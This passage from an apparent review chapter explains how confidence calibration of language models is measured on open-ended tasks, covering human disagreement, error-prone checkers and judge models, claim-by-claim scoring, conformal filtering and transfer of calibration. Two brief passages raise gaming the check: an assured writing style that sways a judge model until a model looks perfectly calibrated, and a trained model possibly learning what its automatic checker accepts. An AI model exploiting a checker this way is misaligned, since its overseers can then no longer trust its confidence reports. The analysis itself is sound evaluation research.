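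Baan and colleagues tested this on roughly 1,500 pairs of sentences, each with 100 human judgements. They compared RoBERTa, an older language model trained to sort text into categories, with an "oracle", an imaginary predictor that reports the exact share of people who chose each answer. They tested RoBERTa before and after temperature scaling.

| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa after temperature scaling | Oracle |
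|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 74% | 74% | 100% |
| ECE against the majority | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Average distance from the human shares | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

The oracle has the worst calibration error of the three, although it describes human opinion perfectly. Its error is large partly because the dataset contains only pairs that earlier annotators had disagreed on. Using the majority answer as the key would do little harm on questions where nearly everyone agrees.

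The last row of the table gives the distance measure that Baan and colleagues propose instead. For each item, it is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the human shares. If people divide 60%, 30% and 10% among three answers and the model gives 80%, 15% and 5%, the distance is (20 + 15 + 5) / 2, or 20 percentage points. The measure needs no bins and can identify a single bad prediction. It also shows that temperature scaling helped less than the fall in ECE suggests. Scaling reduced the number of very bad predictions, but also the number that matched the human shares almost exactly.

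Matching the spread of human answers requires many judgements per item, and careless annotation can look like real disagreement. To find out how well a good predictor could do in practice, Baan and colleagues estimated the share of each answer from only 20 of the 100 judgements. These estimates were far closer to the full results than either version of RoBERTa was, so 20 judgements can be useful, but they still require 20 times as much annotation as a single judgement.

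When a model is scored against the share of people who give each answer, its confidence predicts what people would say, not whether the answer is correct. This is appropriate for a question such as whether a joke is offensive, where people's reactions are what matters. It is a poor target for a medical question that most people get wrong, because the model would score best by giving high probability to the popular mistake.

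### When the checker makes mistakes

Even if a right verdict exists, the checker may not find it. Let q be the share of answers at some confidence level that are truly right, and suppose the checker gives the wrong verdict with probability e, whether the answer is right or wrong. It approves the right answers that it judges correctly and the wrong ones that it misjudges, so

measured accuracy = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e
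= ½ + (1 − 2e)(q − ½).

The errors pull every figure towards 50%. For a perfectly calibrated model, the results are:

| Confidence and true accuracy | Measured accuracy, 10% errors | Measured accuracy, 23% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 72% |
| 70% | 66% | 61% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 26% | 34% |

The model looks overconfident above 50% and underconfident below it, even though its confidence is exactly right throughout. A researcher who knows the error rate e can correct for this by subtracting e from the measured accuracy and dividing by 1 − 2e. With 10% errors, a measured accuracy of 82% becomes (0.82 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.90. But finding e requires a sample of answers whose true verdicts are known, and open-ended tasks don't have one.

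A proper scoring rule doesn't solve this problem, because it rewards the model for reporting the probability that the checker will approve the answer. If the checker errs 10% of the time, a model trained on the Brier score would learn to report 82% confidence when its real chance of being right is 90%.

Random errors at least treat different confidence measures alike. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove this for AUROC. Let s be the share of approved answers that are truly right, and t the share of rejected answers that are truly wrong. If the errors are unrelated to confidence, their result simplifies to

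measured AUROC = ½ + (s + t − 1)(true AUROC − ½).

When s and t are both 90%, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.74. Every measure's AUROC shrinks towards 0.5 by the same factor, so with enough data the best measure still ranks first.

The ranking of confidence measures can change when the same feature of an answer affects both the confidence score and the checker's mistakes. Santilli and colleagues found that length does this. Short answers score higher on the product of token probabilities and also under a common word-overlap marking method that penalizes extra words. A short answer therefore tends to get high confidence and a pass, whether or not it is right. The researchers tested eight kinds of confidence measure with seven marking methods on four sets of questions. Answer length alone was a competitive confidence measure under most of the marking methods based on wording, but it came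 last when language models did the marking.

Judge models also agreed best with people in a check of 450 answers, each marked by four annotators. Calibration research now commonly uses such models. For example, *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) computes ECE and AUROC from the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, which compares each answer with the key. Santilli and colleagues recommend judge models but advise testing them against human verdicts on each new task. In their experiments, the judges compared answers with a reference, which is much easier than judging an essay.

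An assured tone could cause the same problem as length. In the earlier example, a model gives 90% confidence to 50 answers, of which 35 are right, and 60% to another 50, of which 30 are right. Suppose it writes the first 50 in an assured style, which leads the judge to approve 10 of the 15 wrong ones. If the judge makes no other mistakes, it approves 45 of the 50 assured answers (90%) and 30 of the other 50 (60%). These rates match the model's stated confidence, so its ECE falls from 0.10 to zero and it looks perfectly calibrated, even though only 70% of the assured answers are right. Its AUROC also rises, from 0.555 to 0.70.

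Santilli and colleagues suggest that vocabulary or writing style could link stated confidence to a judge's errors, but they did not test this idea. They also warn that using one model as both the judge and the source of confidence is likely to inflate the results.

### How far experts agree on research proposals

Judging a research proposal involves all these difficulties. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Nobody had carried out the proposed projects, so the study used expert preferences as the answer key. Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four scoring each one. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores.

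At first, the experts' preferences matched those of other experts only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% among preferences that an expert still held with strong confidence after discussion. The final test keeps only pairs of proposals that such an expert scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Estimated agreement on these 92 pairs was 77%. A stricter comparison, limited to pairs where another expert had scored both proposals, gave 83% but covered only 50 pairs.

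Recordings of the discussions show why the experts had disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, a mistake that discussion can correct. In another 23%, they had different expectations about things such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21%, they weighted importance, novelty and practicality differently, or combined them differently. More careful reading would not settle the last two kinds of disagreement, and there may be no single right verdict when experts differ in how they weight the criteria.

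The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points. The models erred partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, despite instructions not to. On the 74 pairs that came from different prompts, Fable 5 reached 69%. The models' confidence was also unstable, since reversing the order of two proposals could change the probability a model gave by up to 25 percentage points.

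The experts' 77% agreement measures how often fallible people agree with each other, so it does not mean that the key is wrong 23% of the time. If every pair has a truly better proposal, and the key and the experts who checked it err equally often and independently, each would be wrong about 13% of the time. Judgments made with a calibrated 90% confidence would then match the key about 79% of the time, compared with 72% if the key's error rate were 23%. If the experts share a mistaken belief, the key could be worse than either error rate suggests, and no measure of agreement would reveal it.

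Expert verdicts also take a lot of time. Each expert spent 90 minutes scoring every five prompts and another hour discussing them. With 45 prompts and four experts per prompt, the total was about 90 hours, or roughly one hour for each pair in the final test. The resulting 92 pairs are too few for a useful calibration curve. Ten equal groups would have about nine pairs each, and at 50% accuracy, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 14 points between confidence and measured accuracy. The pairs are also not fully independent, because one proposal can appear in up to ten of them.

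The filtering that makes the verdicts more reliable also removes close calls, where a researcher would most want to know whether a model's confidence is justified. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) chose a less resource-intensive approach for SoundnessBench, a test of whether models can tell if a proposed study's methods are sound. It has 1,099 real proposals with labels derived from reviewers' judgements, and experts judged 327 of them from the proposal alone. A larger set reduces the role of chance, but it does not correct errors that the labels share.

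### Do open-ended tasks need new measures?

Two position papers from 2026 disagree about what should change. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense think the existing scores can stay. The formula for the Brier score is the same for a trivia question and an essay, so the unsolved problem is how to define its two inputs, confidence and correctness. They think researchers should report calibration now wherever a yes-or-no check exists or a standard threshold can create one, and work on the harder cases at the same time. Their example is machine translation, where programs that predict a translation's quality without a reference could already serve as a source of confidence, but researchers rarely report the programs' scores as confidence.

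This position keeps the ordinary meaning of a confidence figure, but its weakness is the standard threshold. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense accept that reducing a free-text answer to right or wrong leaves out important detail. The trivia experiment with a moving threshold suggests another problem, since the choice of threshold can determine which confidence measure looks best.

Hu and colleagues argue that different kinds of output need different targets. They distinguish four forms of calibration:

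| Form | What the researcher tests | What it should match |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | Outcomes the model samples | Probabilities specified in the request |
| Semantic | Confidence in a claim | Whether the claim is correct |
| Distributional | The range of valid outputs the model gives | A reference distribution |
| Metacognitive | The model's estimate of its ability, or of an action's value | Actual success or benefit |

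The semantic form is calibration as defined for checkable questions, and the other forms cover failures that it misses. If someone asks for a random number from 1 to 10, "7" is a valid reply, but Hu and colleagues report that GPT-4o may give it more than 60% of the time. Similarly, a model that names the Seine every time someone asks for a French river is always right and can justifiably state 100% confidence, but comparing its answers with a reference distribution would show that it gives a narrow picture of French rivers.

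Hu and colleagues consider the objection that the four failures are separate problems with separate causes. For example, looking facts up can reduce false statements, while more random sampling can increase variety. They reply that such fixes work around a shared weakness, the model's inability to represent its own uncertainty accurately. This reply is not fully convincing, because their framework can describe all four failures as a mismatch between two distributions or quantities without showing that they have a common cause. Hu and colleagues themselves call the framework diagnostic rather than causal.

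Their proposal also requires someone to choose the reference distribution. For "What book should I read next?", the reference could be what librarians recommend, what similar readers enjoyed or what the public buys. A model could match one of these and miss the others. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the reliability of such comparisons depends on how researchers define the target.

The two positions are compatible if they apply to different decisions. Someone deciding whether to follow one piece of advice needs the probability that it is good enough, and existing scores can test that probability once people agree on what "good enough" means. Someone checking whether a model offers a fair range of advice needs a reference distribution, because a confidence figure for a single reply doesn't measure variety.

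*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a long text as calibrated if its readers can use it to make calibrated predictions about related questions. For example, a biography might give a 30% chance that its subject studied in Paris. It would do well if, over many such questions, readers' probabilities matched how often the predicted answers were correct. The approach suits texts that make factual claims, but it still needs questions with known answers, and there may be none for whether an essay is elegant or advice is wise.

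## Can a long answer be scored claim by claim?

Splitting a long answer into single claims makes much of it checkable if the answer consists mainly of facts recorded elsewhere. The method works well for biographies but badly for arguments and advice, because much of their quality depends on how the claims fit together and what the writer chose to include.

### Scoring a biography of ten claims

A language model first splits the long answer into claims that each state one fact, then rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "she" with a name. A program then searches for evidence, and a person or a judge model judges each claim against that evidence. Finally, the experimenter assigns a confidence to each claim and scores the claims as if they were short answers.

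Suppose a model writes this about an invented engineer: "Ada Kerrin was an Irish engineer, born in Cork in 1921. She studied in Dublin and designed the Carrow Bridge, which opened in 1958 and won her a medal. She played chess for her county and died in 1990." A checker compares the claims with an encyclopedia.

| Claim | Confidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ada Kerrin was Irish | 90% | Supported |
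| 2. Ada Kerrin was an engineer | 90% | Supported |
| 3. Ada Kerrin was born in Cork | 60% | Supported |
| 4. Ada Kerrin was born in 1921 | 60% | Contradicted |
| 5. Ada Kerrin studied in Dublin | 90% | Supported |
| 6. Ada Kerrin designed the Carrow Bridge | 90% | Contradicted |
| 7. The Carrow Bridge opened in 1958 | 90% | Supported |
| 8. Ada Kerrin won a medal for designing the Carrow Bridge | 60% | Contradicted |
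| 9. Ada Kerrin played chess for her county | 30% | Not mentioned |
| 10. Ada Kerrin died in 1990 | 30% | Supported |

If only supported claims count as right, accuracy is 60%. Average confidence is 69%, so the model is overconfident by 9 points. The ECE is 0.17, the Brier score is 0.231 and the AUROC is 0.69. Ten claims are far too few for a reliable result, so researchers pool the claims from many texts.

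The marking rules can change the result a lot, as the chess claim shows. Leaving it out would reduce the overconfidence to 7 points. If the claim is true and the encyclopedia doesn't mention it, the model is underconfident by 1 point.

### FActScore and SAFE

Claim-by-claim marking was first used to measure factual accuracy, without confidence figures. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people, and annotators checked each claim against Wikipedia. Whole sentences would have been too coarse to mark, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. The FActScore is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, and ChatGPT scored 58%. Two annotators marked the same tenth of the biographies and agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on the system.

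Human marking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built automatic checkers, which find relevant Wikipedia passages and have a language model judge whether each claim is true. For each of the three systems, the best checker came within two points of the score from human marking. But no single checker was best for all three, and one overestimated ChatGPT's score by 17 points.

A checker can get the overall score right while misjudging many individual claims. If it accepts ten false claims and rejects ten true ones, the FActScore doesn't change, but a calibration test pairs 20 confidence figures with the wrong verdict. Min and colleagues found that the checker based on ChatGPT judged single claims better than its main alternative, but often gave less accurate overall scores because most of its mistakes were in the same direction. An accurate overall score is therefore weak evidence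 that a checker is good enough for calibration.

They also found that claims near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the beginning. Early claims tend to cover well-documented facts such as nationality, and one mistake can lead to others. A test made of separate short questions would not show how mistakes lead to further mistakes within an answer.

LongFact, a test from 2024, extends the method to other subjects. Its checker, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), splits a response into facts and uses GPT-3.5 with Google searches to check them, according to *HalluLens* (2025). LongFact also rewards a response for containing enough facts. Its score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of claims that the evidence supports, and recall is the number of supported claims divided by a target K, capped at 1. With K set to 12,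 the Kerrin biography has a precision of 60%, a recall of 50% and a score of about 55%.

*FactAlign* (2024) used a cheaper version of SAFE that searched Wikipedia instead of Google. This version's counts of supported and unsupported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 and 0.82, respectively. Both checkers are automatic, so these correlations don't establish how often either agrees with people.

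### Training a model to give confidence in each claim

A single confidence figure for a whole answer, such as RLCR trains a model to give, can't tell a reader which sentence to doubt. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason about a request and then list its claims with a confidence for each. Their method, CURE, has three stages:

- The model learns the format from examples. Reinforcement learning then rewards claims that are relevant, checkable and faithful to the model's reasoning.
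- A larger model corrects the confidence figures to fit the verdicts of an automatic checker, without changing the claims. The first model trains to prefer the corrected versions.
- Reinforcement learning rewards true claims. It adjusts only the wording of the claims, so as not to disturb the confidence figures.

In the last stage, a true claim gains 0.4 points and a false one loses 0.6. A claim with probability q of being true has an expected reward of q − 0.6, so including it raises the expected reward only when q is above 60%. Users can also have the model leave out claims below a threshold they set.

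On FactBench, a collection of varied requests for information, CURE reduced calibration error from 16.2 to 13.6 percentage points and raised AUROC from 0.541 to 0.667. On LongFact, the share of true claims rose from 74.5% to 90.2%, and AUROC rose from 0.591 to 0.669. On biographies, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but calibration error also rose, from 12.4 to 18.9 points, and AUROC fell from 0.691 to 0.676.

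Liu and Wang say the untrained model is better calibrated on biographies because its confidence is uniformly low on a task where it is often wrong. This could explain its low calibration error, but uniform confidence would give an AUROC near 0.5. The comparison also mixes two kinds of confidence, since the untrained model's scores came from token probabilities, while CURE stated its own. CURE was trained and tested with the same automatic checker, so part of its gain may come from learning what that checker accepts.

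The researchers also tried rewarding true claims and accurate confidence together. About 95% of the model's confidence scores then rose above 0.9, because true claims came to outnumber false ones, so high confidence usually earned a reward. The best joint version had a calibration error of 14.3 points, close to CURE's, but an AUROC of only 0.621, so separate training mainly improved how well confidence distinguished true claims from false ones.

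### When simpler methods do better

*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda, 2026) estimates confidence in each claim without retraining the model. GPT-4o-mini splits an answer into claims of at most 15 words. Each claim's confidence is a weighted average of how often it appears in other sampled answers and a score based on the model's stated confidence or token probabilities. Temperature or Platt scaling then corrects the result.

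They tested this method on trivia questions from TriviaQA and on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. The next table compares the method's calibration error, in percentage points, with the lowest error among simpler methods that give one confidence score for the whole answer.

| Model | TriviaQA: best simpler method | TriviaQA: claim-level | TruthfulQA: best simpler method | TruthfulQA: claim-level |
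|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3 | 20.0 | 15.4 | 50.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 12.3 | 5.7 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.4 | 12.6 | 6.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 0.6 | 11.8 | 41.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.7 | 8.7 | 31.4 | 6.6 |

Claim-level confidence beat the best of several simpler methods only for GPT-4o on TriviaQA and DeepSeek-R1 on TruthfulQA. That comparison favours the simpler methods, because the best one was picked after seeing the results, but temperature scaling alone beat the claim-level method for the three small models on both tests. On TriviaQA, GPT-4o's claim-level confidence had very low error, but its AUROC was 0.623, compared with 0.765 for the model's uncorrected whole-answer confidence.

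Abbasli and colleagues conclude that confidence alone is not enough for questions with false premises, because a model may state the same misconception confidently every time. Both tests use short questions, where often only one claim matters, so they are poor evidence of whether the method can find the wrong sentence in a long, mostly correct answer, which is its main attraction.

### A benchmark that marks only the final answer

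The largest recent test of calibration in long answers scores only the final result, not individual claims. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 open models to questions in science and mathematics. The responses averaged about 2,400 tokens on GPQA, the hardest set. They marked each response only on its final number or its conclusion about whether a proposed option was right, so a response that reached the right number through faulty physics counted as right.

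The researchers chose this rule because people or judge models marking the reasoning would make mistakes that would be hard to distinguish from bad calibration. They also left out methods that give a confidence for each claim. They compared stated confidence, P(True), sampled agreement on the final answer, and a method that multiplies the confidence figures for all the tokens in a response. The last method gave figures near zero for almost every long response. Stated confidence and P(True) were mostly high whether or not the answer was right.

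Only sampled agreement was well calibrated, but one of the main summary measures is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers, and a method that was always 20 points too confident could still have a perfect correlation. Müller and colleagues note that agreement fails when a model repeats the same mistake, which may be why agreement did well here but badly on SimpleQA. The benchmark therefore supports using agreement to judge the conclusion of a long calculation, but provides no evidence about confidence in the steps.

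### Calibration judged by what readers predict

Band and colleagues judge a text by whether readers who rely on it make calibrated predictions about related questions, so they don't have to score every claim. Under this definition, calibration depends on the reader as well as the text, since two people may interpret "probably" differently.

They trained Llama 2 7B to write such texts in two stages. In the first, the model wrote many paragraphs on the same subject, and a second model merged them into a summary whose confidence statements matched how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named one band and 5% another, the summary would report both with suitable confidence. The first model then learned to imitate these summaries. In the second stage, a simulated reader answered a trivia question using only the model's paragraph, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability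 the reader gave to the right answer. This is a proper scoring rule, so the model does best when its paragraph leads the reader to accurate probabilities.

Human readers made better-calibrated predictions from these paragraphs than from those of a model trained only for factual accuracy, with similar or better accuracy. The researchers had told readers to ignore what they already knew, so the result applies to people who rely on the text. With simulated readers, the improvement extended to science and biomedical questions. The model also wrote better-calibrated biographies, although it had not been trained on that task. Band and colleagues attribute part of its higher accuracy on biographies to less precise claims, though. In one example, the model expressed uncertainty about whether a racing-car designer came from Ireland or Scotland but described his profound impact on the sport as "certain".

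### Removing claims until the rest are true

Some users would prefer a shorter text with no errors to a longer one with a percentage beside each claim. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, remove the least certain claims until the chance that the text still contains an error is no more than a chosen level, α. Their method adapts conformal prediction, a statistical technique for setting thresholds with a guaranteed error rate. It has four steps:

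1. Collect n texts written for similar requests, and mark every claim in them.
2. For each text, find the lowest confidence threshold at which all the claims that remain are true.
3. Sort these n thresholds from lowest to highest, and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Remove the claims below that threshold from each new text.

Suppose there are 99 marked texts and α is 20%, so the method takes the 80th threshold. If a new text comes from the same source as the others, the threshold it needs is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions among theirs. There is therefore an 80% chance that the 80th threshold is high enough, and

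P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof doesn't require calibrated confidence figures, but with poor figures the method has to remove more true claims. In the Kerrin biography, a threshold of 90% would leave five claims, including the false one that she designed the bridge. Only a threshold above 90% would remove every error, and it would also remove every true claim, leaving an empty text, which counts as true.

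Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 requests from each of three sets and marked the claims by hand. They could verify every claim in only about a quarter of the original biographies. Filtering raised this share to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. On mathematics problems, removing about 10% of the steps raised the share of fully correct solutions by about 15 percentage points.

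The guarantee assumes that the verdicts on the marked texts are right, and that those texts and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It also holds only on average, so the rate can be much lower for some groups, such as texts about obscure people. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) extends the guarantee to each group, but someone has to define the groups and provide marked texts for each.

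Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested filtering on models that answer from reference documents. The guarantee failed when the new material differed from the marked texts or contained distracting information. When they required high factual accuracy, filtering often left texts with little or no content. They recommend also reporting the share of texts that keep at least one claim, and how often a filtered text still contains enough correct information to answer the question.

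### Making claims vaguer

Deleting claims helps little when an answer has only one. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025), Jiang, Liu and Van Durme make the claim less specific instead. They sample 100 answers to a question, group them by meaning, and start with the most common answer. They add similar answers to form larger and larger sets, and GPT-4o writes a claim to cover each set. They use a collection of questions with known answers to determine how large a set is needed to reach a chosen accuracy.

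Llama 3 8B wrongly named Kyiv as the birthplace of the performer Pepi Litman. A vaguer answer, a major cultural centre "in central or eastern Ukraine", was still wrong. Removing the region made the answer true, but a true statement about the country doesn't help someone who needs to know the city. By giving vaguer answers, the small model beat GPT-4o's 38% accuracy on SimpleQA, but its answers also contained less information by a separate measure.

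### What a list of claims leaves out

Claims in the same text often depend on each other, so 1,000 claims from 100 texts provide less evidence about calibration than 1,000 separate questions. In the Kerrin biography, for example, claims 6 and 8 contain the same mistake. To allow for this dependence, the margin of error should be calculated with each text as one unit. In a chain of reasoning, removing a step can also make later steps meaningless. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which ordinary filtering removes the second of two equations but keeps the line that sets them equal.

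Rubin-Toles and colleagues require each remaining step to follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the steps before it. GPT-4o maps which steps rely on which, and the filter keeps a step only if it also keeps the steps that support it. On mathematics problems, this met a 90% target while keeping at least 80% of the original claims. It is a good partial answer for mathematics, although they acknowledge that whether a step "follows" depends partly on the reader's expertise.

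Trivial claims are another problem because they improve the scores without helping the reader. Suppose the Kerrin biography had five more claims such as "Ada Kerrin was a person", all true and with 100% confidence. Accuracy would rise from 60% to 73%, and ECE would fall from 0.17 to 0.11. Jiang and colleagues respond to this weakness in FActScore by first selecting the more informative claims. CURE's reward gives 0.4 points for any true claim, however obvious, so CURE has to rely on a separate relevance check.

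Omissions are harder to score. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that describes her exclusion from the line of succession but not how she returned to it and became queen. Every claim in such a biography can be true even though it omits the most important event. F1@K partly addresses this by rewarding longer answers, but it would give the same credit for any other true facts. A list of facts that a good answer should contain works better, and Liu and Wang measure recall using a test with such lists. Someone still has to decide what belongs on each list, so an answer key is needed again.

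Some claims have no source to check. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims from the search-based system Perplexity that annotators had marked as unsupported. Seven were errors that could be found only by reading the whole Wikipedia page, often because the page didn't mention something it should have if the claim were true. Another five were subjective. Searching the wider web, as SAFE does, helps with obscure facts, but it can't settle a forecast or whether a new research idea will work.

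A text can state its facts correctly and still draw a conclusion they don't support. Suppose a report correctly states that 15 of 20 patients improved after taking a drug and concludes that the drug works, but omits that 15 of 20 untreated patients improved too. A checker would pass every factual claim and find no encyclopedia entry to check the conclusion against. The method of Rubin-Toles and colleagues can reject a step that doesn't follow, but it treats each step as either deducible or not, whereas medical evidence usually supports a conclusion only to some degree. None of these methods scores how well evidence supports a conclusion. Even if a checker marked the conclusion wrong, FActScore would give that error the same weight as a wrong date.

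## Does calibration learned on checkable questions carry over to other tasks?

A developer could train and test a model's confidence on questions that have an answer key, then rely on that confidence for questions without one. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) mention this hope in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* when they explain why calibration matters. Models make statements whose truth nobody yet knows, such as economic forecasts and claims about open problems in science, and readers need to know how far to trust those statements.

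Calibration learned on checkable questions carries over to other tasks only if training teaches the model to recognise when its own answer is likely to be wrong. Training might instead teach it which kinds of question it usually gets wrong. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, compare this second possibility to an English speaker listening to a friend who dabbles in many languages. If the listener knows how often the friend makes mistakes in each language, they can recognise a language by its sound and predict the error rate without understanding a word. They can't do this for a language whose error rate they haven't learned. A model with only this kind of knowledge would look well calibrated on questions similar to its training questions, so a fair test needs unfamiliar tasks.

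### The first transfer tests

Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on about 10,000 arithmetic questions, mostly addition and subtraction. They then tested it on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime below 208. GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the training tasks and 65% on the tasks with several right answers, so to be well calibrated it had to raise its confidence on a type of question it had not seen in training.

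The model's calibration partly carried over. On the questions with several answers, its Brier score was 0.220, better than the 0.341 from always giving the same confidence, fitted to the training set, though the model was still underconfident. On multiplication and division, it scored 0.155, no better than the 0.153 from the fixed confidence.

The training also encouraged the model to recognise types of question, because each target was GPT-3's average accuracy on that type, whether or not the particular answer was right. To see whether shallow cues could explain the results, Lin and colleagues fitted a simple formula based on the number of digits, the operation and the number format. The formula did clearly worse than GPT-3 on multiplication and division (0.177 against 0.127) but almost as well on the several-answer questions (0.297 against 0.290). Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the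 content and format of their questions did not change much.

Kadavath and colleagues tried a bigger change, training their predictor of P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer, on trivia alone and testing it on other kinds of task. For comparison, they trained a second predictor on trivia, arithmetic, Python programming and filling in the last word of a passage. They trained neither predictor on the word problems in GSM8K.

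| Test questions | AUROC: trivia only | AUROC: four tasks | Brier: trivia only | Brier: four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| Missing last word | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Discrimination carried over better than calibration. On arithmetic, the predictor trained on trivia was very good at separating questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, but its Brier score was more than four times that of the predictor trained on arithmetic. On the missing-word task, it assigned low confidence to everything and scored worse than a constant prediction of 50% would have.

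Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether P(IK) reflects a model's own knowledge or just how hard a question is for any model. They compared two models with different training texts on the trivia questions that only one of them got right. Each model's P(IK) was higher on the questions it could answer itself, but only by five to seven percentage points. P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, which a record of error rates by topic would not explain. For a question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer.

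### What ten models learned to predict

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions came from an academic test (MMLU-Pro), a medical test (MedMCQA) and computer-generated sums. The researchers left whole topics, such as philosophy and ophthalmology, out of the training questions and included them only in the tests. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the predictions of a probe that read the models' activations had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy.

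To find out what the probe had learned, Yax and colleagues calculated two quantities from the probabilities that the original model gave to the options. Accuracy is the probability of the right option. The other quantity, which they call output consistency, measures how concentrated the probabilities are:

concentration = 1 − H / log M,

where H is the entropy of the option probabilities and M is the number of options. It is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts everything on one option. The next table gives three invented cases for a question with four options, where A is right.

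| Probabilities of A, B, C and D | Accuracy | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 97% | 0.88 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 1%, 97%, 1%, 1% | 1% | 0.88 |

Accuracy and concentration differ when the model firmly prefers a wrong option. On a graph of confidence against accuracy, a predictor that tracks accuracy gives a straight line, while one that tracks concentration gives a U shape because its confidence is high both where the model is reliably right and where it is reliably wrong.

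On medical topics outside the training set, the predictor for Qwen3.5-9B produced the U-shaped curve. Its confidence correlated more strongly with concentration (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate expected from random guessing, although the model did worse than that on many questions. Results were similar for most of the other models on the medical and academic tests.

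The pattern reversed on arithmetic, where confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with concentration. The arithmetic test questions were easy multiplications, and the training set contained harder multiplications and easy additions, so every test question closely resembled some training questions. Yax and colleagues suspected that this similarity explained the difference, so they tested every predictor on all the sets. Predictors trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but concentration on academic and medical questions. Those trained on academic or medical questions tracked concentration on every set. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence also tracked accuracy less and concentration more as the questions became less similar to the training data.

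The correlation between concentration and the predictor's confidence peaked early in training and then held steady. On the academic and medical sets, the predictor's confidence began to track accuracy later, and only on the training questions. Yax and colleagues describe concentration as first-person knowledge, which a model can read from its own state for any question. They liken accuracy tracking to the third-person knowledge of an observer who has watched the model's past performance.

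The probe might simply have been reading the option probabilities, which the end of the network encodes almost directly. Yax and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the probe halfway through the network. There it still tracked concentration but largely stopped tracking accuracy, the opposite of what we would expect if it had only been reading the option probabilities.

### Why consistent errors escape

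Concentration of probability is a useful signal, since a model that does well on a subject usually puts most of its probability on right answers. But like agreement between sampled answers, it cannot reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. Yax and colleagues conclude that such errors may be undetectable without information from outside the model. This is plausible for questions of pure recall, because a model that could detect that its most probable answer was wrong could have used that information to choose another.

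The evidence is weaker for tasks where a model can check its work. The models in this experiment did no reasoning and predicted their accuracy before they answered, whereas a model that has written out a calculation may find an error in it. The main results are also correlations, which do not measure how many percentage points the confidence figures were off by. On the academic and medical tests, confidence's correlation with concentration was only 0.12 higher on average than its correlation with accuracy, so confidence was still quite informative about accuracy on those tests.

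### Reports of better transfer

Kapoor and colleagues were more optimistic. They trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to judge whether a given answer was right, using about 20,000 graded answers from 16 benchmarks. They then tested the models on MMLU's exam questions, both with the options and in a version they call "open-ended", which removes the options but keeps the answer key. The models' confidence estimates were about as good on the social sciences, which were almost absent from the training data, as on other subjects. Training on one format also helped with the other.

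They also tested whether their models had learned only which kinds of questions tend to be answered wrongly. They replaced each answer with a wrong one but kept the label for whether the original answer was right, so only the question could help predict the label. A model trained this way did surprisingly well, but clearly worse than one trained on the real answers. Recognising hard questions therefore explains much, but not all, of the performance. Self-knowledge seems to have mattered little, since Mistral 7B was better at spotting LLaMA-2 7B's errors than LLaMA-2 7B was.

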